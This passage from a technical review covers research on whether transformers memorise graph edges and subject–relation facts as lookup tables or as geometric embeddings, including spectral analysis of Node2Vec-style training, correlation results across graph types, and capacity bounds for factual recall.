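The geometry is also not clearly a more compact description of the data than a lookup table. For a graph with nodes $V$ and edges $E$, a lookup table takes about $|E| \log_2 |V|$ bits if it stores each edge in one direction. A geometry with $m$ coordinates per node and $\Delta$ distinguishable values per coordinate takes $|V|\, m \log_2 \Delta$ bits. For a 15-node cycle in two dimensions, with the paper's estimate of $|V|/2$ values per coordinate, the table takes 59 bits and the geometry takes 87. Storing both directions doubles the table to 117 bits, but a small transformer formed a geometry even when it saw each edge in only one direction. The geometry has no clear advantage in the size of the weights either. Compression works when many data points follow from a short rule, and here no edge can be inferred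 from the others.

These tests rule out simple versions of the four explanations, but one of the paper's experiments suggests that optimisation still matters. On the 15-node cycle, embeddings initialised with a standard deviation of 0.02 became geometric without any regularisation. When the initial standard deviation was 1 and the learning rate was low, the model learned a pure lookup table. Raising the learning rate or adding weight decay restored the geometry, as did dropout with a slightly higher learning rate. So whether the model learns a lookup table or a geometry depends partly on how far training moves the embeddings from their random starting point.

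### Where the global information comes from

To study the geometry without a competing lookup table, Noroozizadeh and colleagues removed everything between the embedding and the unembedding and made the two share weights. The remaining model, a simple form of the graph-embedding method Node2Vec, computes $\Phi(u)^\top\Phi(v)$ and is trained with cross-entropy to predict a node's neighbours. Its embeddings align with the graph's leading eigenvectors, each of which assigns a number to every node.

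Let $A$ be the adjacency matrix, with a 1 for each edge and 0 elsewhere. An eigenvector $x$ satisfies $Ax = \lambda x$, so the values at a node's neighbours add up to $\lambda$ times the value at the node. The coordinates in the seven-node example are an eigenvector with $\lambda = \sqrt2$. For the middle node of arm A, the neighbours' values add up to $0.71 + 0.71 \approx 1.41$, which is $\sqrt2 \times 1$.

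The power $A^\ell$ counts the walks of length $\ell$ between each pair of nodes. It has the same eigenvectors as $A$, with eigenvalues $\lambda^\ell$. In the example, the next positive eigenvalue is 0.77, so the pattern that separates the arms is 1.8 times as strong as the next one in $A$, but 11.7 times as strong in $A^4$. Long-distance relations depend mostly on the leading patterns, so a model that keeps only those retains global information, even though it was trained only on single edges.

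In earlier theories, a model drops the rest because it has too few dimensions, stops training early or is penalised for large weights. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that a model trained with cross-entropy drops the rest without any of these. Their model had 100 dimensions, far more than the number of nodes, but still learned a two-dimensional embedding of the cycle.

Their analysis begins with the update rule. Let the rows of $V$ be the embeddings, $P$ the matrix of predicted probabilities, and $D^{-1}A$ the matrix of true ones, in which each neighbour of a node has an equal share. A step of size $\eta$ changes the embeddings by

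$$\Delta V = \eta\, C V, \qquad C = (D^{-1}A - P) + (D^{-1}A - P)^\top .$$

As in Bietti and colleagues' lemma, the update depends on the true probabilities minus the predicted ones. In general $P$ changes in a complicated way, but on a cycle the symmetry keeps the eigenvectors fixed, so the calculation can be done by hand.

In a ring of six nodes, the eigenvectors are waves that go round the ring a whole number of times. Averaging a wave over a node's two neighbours multiplies it by a factor $a$, and averaging it with the predicted probabilities as weights multiplies it by a factor $p$. The wave's strength in the embeddings grows at the rate $2(a - p)$. If the embeddings start long and nearly orthogonal, the model's prediction for each node is the node itself, so $p = 1$ for every wave.

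| Wave | $a$ | Rate at the start | $p$ at the end | Rate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same value everywhere | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Once round the ring | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Twice round | −0.5 | −3 | 0.14 | −1.28 |
| Alternating signs | −1 | −4 | 0.05 | −2.10 |

As the waves shrink, the embeddings become less orthogonal and $p$ falls. The wave that goes once round stops shrinking when its $p$ reaches 0.5. The last two waves could stop only if $p$ became negative, which cannot happen here because the scores are inner products of the embeddings with themselves. Those waves therefore die out, however many dimensions are available. Apart from the constant wave, which does not affect the softmax, the embeddings end up as a regular hexagon:

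| Distance in the ring | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score in a lookup table | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Score after Node2Vec training | 1.16 | 0.58 | −0.58 | −1.16 |

The scores distinguish nodes two steps apart from nodes three steps apart, although nothing in the data does. Waves with positive $a$ can also disappear. In a ring of 15 nodes, the wave that completes two cycles around the ring has $a = 0.67$, but its $p$ settles at 0.70, so it shrinks to zero.

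Because the weights are shared, a node's score with itself is the squared length of its embedding, so the model cannot avoid predicting the node it has just read. In the six-node ring, it gives that node a probability of 0.39 and each neighbour only 0.22. This constraint also makes training settle at finite scores, whereas the scores in the free model of Zhao and colleagues keep growing.

For other graphs, the argument relies on the softmax leaving the eigenvectors nearly unchanged, which Noroozizadeh and colleagues observed but could not prove. On graphs where some nodes have more neighbours than others, the constant pattern can also grow slowly, and training has to stop before that pattern dominates.

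Models with separate unembeddings or a trainable layer in the middle can also represent patterns with negative eigenvalues. These patterns alternate in sign along a path, so neighbours end up far apart and nodes two steps apart end up close together. The embeddings still encode the graph, but distances between them no longer follow distances in the graph. The alternating patterns make the model less likely to predict the current node again, and they largely disappear when the training data include an edge from each node to itself.

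The transformer's geometry resembles that of Node2Vec but is less tidy. Noroozizadeh and colleagues conjecture that a transformer mixes the geometry with a lookup table. The two-layer model cannot explain why the geometry prevails in a transformer, because it has almost no way to form a lookup table. The paper leaves that question open.

### Graphs that produce no geometry

Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026), in *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, trained eight-layer transformers on 60-node graphs until the models had memorised the edges. They then measured the rank correlation between distances in the graph and distances between the final-layer vectors. A correlation of 1 means that both distances rank the pairs of nodes in the same order.

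| Graph | Main experiment | All edges in both directions |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Cycle | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Every node has three edges | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Small world: a ring with some long-range links | 0.63 | 0.66 |

In the main experiment, only the small-world graph had edges in both directions. The results for the chain and the cycle conflict with the claim that models tend to memorise geometrically. A zigzag could lower the correlation, but it is unlikely to be the cause in the main experiment. There, the ratio of vector distance to graph distance varied by a factor of about 62 on the cycle, close to the 59 expected if all the vectors were exactly the same distance apart. The vectors were therefore almost the same distance from one another, as in a lookup table.

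Reddy and colleagues attribute the difference to symmetry, arguing that a geometry emerges when nodes are not interchangeable. Their data only partly support this. The correlation was 0.56 for a highly symmetric ring, in which each node is linked to its four nearest neighbours, but only 0.04 for a one-way chain, which has no symmetry.

Shared neighbours may explain more. In Zhao and Thrampoulidis's theory, two contexts get similar vectors if the same tokens can follow both. No two nodes in a one-way chain or cycle have the same successor, so the theory predicts that their vectors will be equally spaced. In a small-world graph, many nearby nodes share neighbours. Adding reverse edges to a chain gives nodes two steps apart a shared neighbour, and the correlation rose slightly with this change.

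This could also be why reverse edges mattered in the large path-star graphs. Transformers trained only on edges leading away from the root could not find paths in either direction. Those trained only on edges leading back to the root could trace a path from leaf to root but not the reverse. Noroozizadeh and colleagues could not tell whether missing reverse edges damage the geometry or only the model's ability to use it. Shared neighbours cannot be the whole explanation, because their small transformer formed a geometry on a one-way cycle. The two studies differ in graph size, depth and training settings, and the 15-node experiments show that such settings can change the outcome.

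All this evidence comes from symbolic graphs with one token per node. On trees that branch at every node, the transformer found paths to unseen leaves more often than chance, but it did much worse when the whole branch was missing from the path-finding examples.

### Facts about several relations

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to facts with a subject and a relation. The task has $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, and each relation pairs the subjects at random with $N$ possible answers. All relations share the same set of answers, so the voting construction of Nichani and colleagues would not work.

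In the theorem's construction, each subject's embedding consists of $R$ blocks, one for each of the subject's answers. A small feed-forward layer uses the relation in the prompt to select which block to pass on, but doesn't store any answers itself. An embedding dimension of $6R\log N + 1$ is enough, and the feed-forward layer needs a width of only about $R \log N$.

Trained models behaved similarly. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, learned embeddings needed at most 128 dimensions for perfect recall, while frozen embeddings needed at least 512. As the number of subjects $N$ grew, the required dimension rose in proportion to $\log N$ for learned embeddings. For frozen embeddings, it rose roughly in proportion to $N$ if the feed-forward width stayed fixed, and to $\sqrt N$ if the width grew with the dimension.

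The facts do not necessarily take up less space, because their storage has moved from the matrices into the embedding table. At 128 dimensions, the subjects' embeddings contain eight trained numbers per fact, and a random choice among 4,096 answers carries 12 bits.

The best evidence for the mechanism comes from an experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues. They froze a trained network, replaced all the facts with new random ones, and calculated new subject embeddings from the directions in which the old embeddings had encoded each relation's answers. With these embeddings, the frozen network recalled a substantial share of the new facts. A feed-forward layer that stored the old facts as a lookup table could not have recalled them.

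In models with too few dimensions, 78–84% of the errors were answers to a different question about the same subject, compared with 0.4% expected by chance. At matched accuracy, such errors made up 84% of the total with learned embeddings and 39% with frozen ones. During the plateau in factual recall, models instead give answers that fit the relation but not the subject.

The theory also shows that a geometry has limits for multi-step reasoning. For a question that chains $k$ relations, such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?", the constructions that answer in one pass need either a feed-forward width of about $NR$ or about $R^k \log N$ embedding dimensions. A lower bound shows that this trade-off is nearly unavoidable. With $R = 16$ relations and $k = 3$ steps, $R^k$ is already 4,096. If the model writes down each intermediate answer, about $R\log N + k$ dimensions are enough. The path-star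 task avoids the one-pass requirement because all the nodes on an arm can share a direction, a structure that random relations lack.

The evidence is weaker for pretrained models. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear maps from a model's internal vector at a subject's last token to the output vector of the right answer. On facts from Wikipedia that the models already knew, the maps ranked the right token first for 53–55% of held-out subjects, while always guessing the most common answer was right for 14–18%. The maps worked best on vectors from about three quarters of the way through the network and much less well on the input embeddings. The layers in between therefore have to build most of this structure from the tokens of a name, and they could do so with a lookup table. The maps also don't establish that the model uses the information they recover.

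### Earlier results that assume frozen embeddings

The capacity thresholds for random vectors depend most directly on this assumption. They do not limit a model whose embeddings can be adapted to the facts. Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti had already shown this for inputs that share an output.

Li and colleagues' analysis of Muon also assumes fixed embeddings for subjects, relations and answers. In the simplest theory of Muon, the gradient's singular values match the frequencies of the facts. If training moves related facts into shared directions, this match no longer holds, and the predicted advantage for rare facts could shrink or grow. The language-model experiments with Muon also trained the embeddings, so only the explanation of their results depends on the assumption of fixed embeddings.

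The same applies to the account of factual recall. The plateau also appeared in an ordinary transformer, so it does not depend on frozen embeddings. But the claim that the facts must then be in the output-value or feed-forward matrices becomes doubtful.

The induction-head results are less affected. An induction head has to copy whatever token comes next, so placing particular tokens close together doesn't help with the task, and Bietti and colleagues saw broadly similar training when they let the embeddings change. The linear theories of Saxe and colleagues and of Zhao and Thrampoulidis need no revision on this point, because they model the training of both factors of the product and already describe a kind of geometry.

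Geometric storage could also affect editing methods such as ROME, which change a single matrix. If a model stores a fact in an embedding's position, moving that embedding changes its relation to every other node. Noroozizadeh and colleagues cite work by Nishi and colleagues in which facts became difficult to edit when they formed a cycle.
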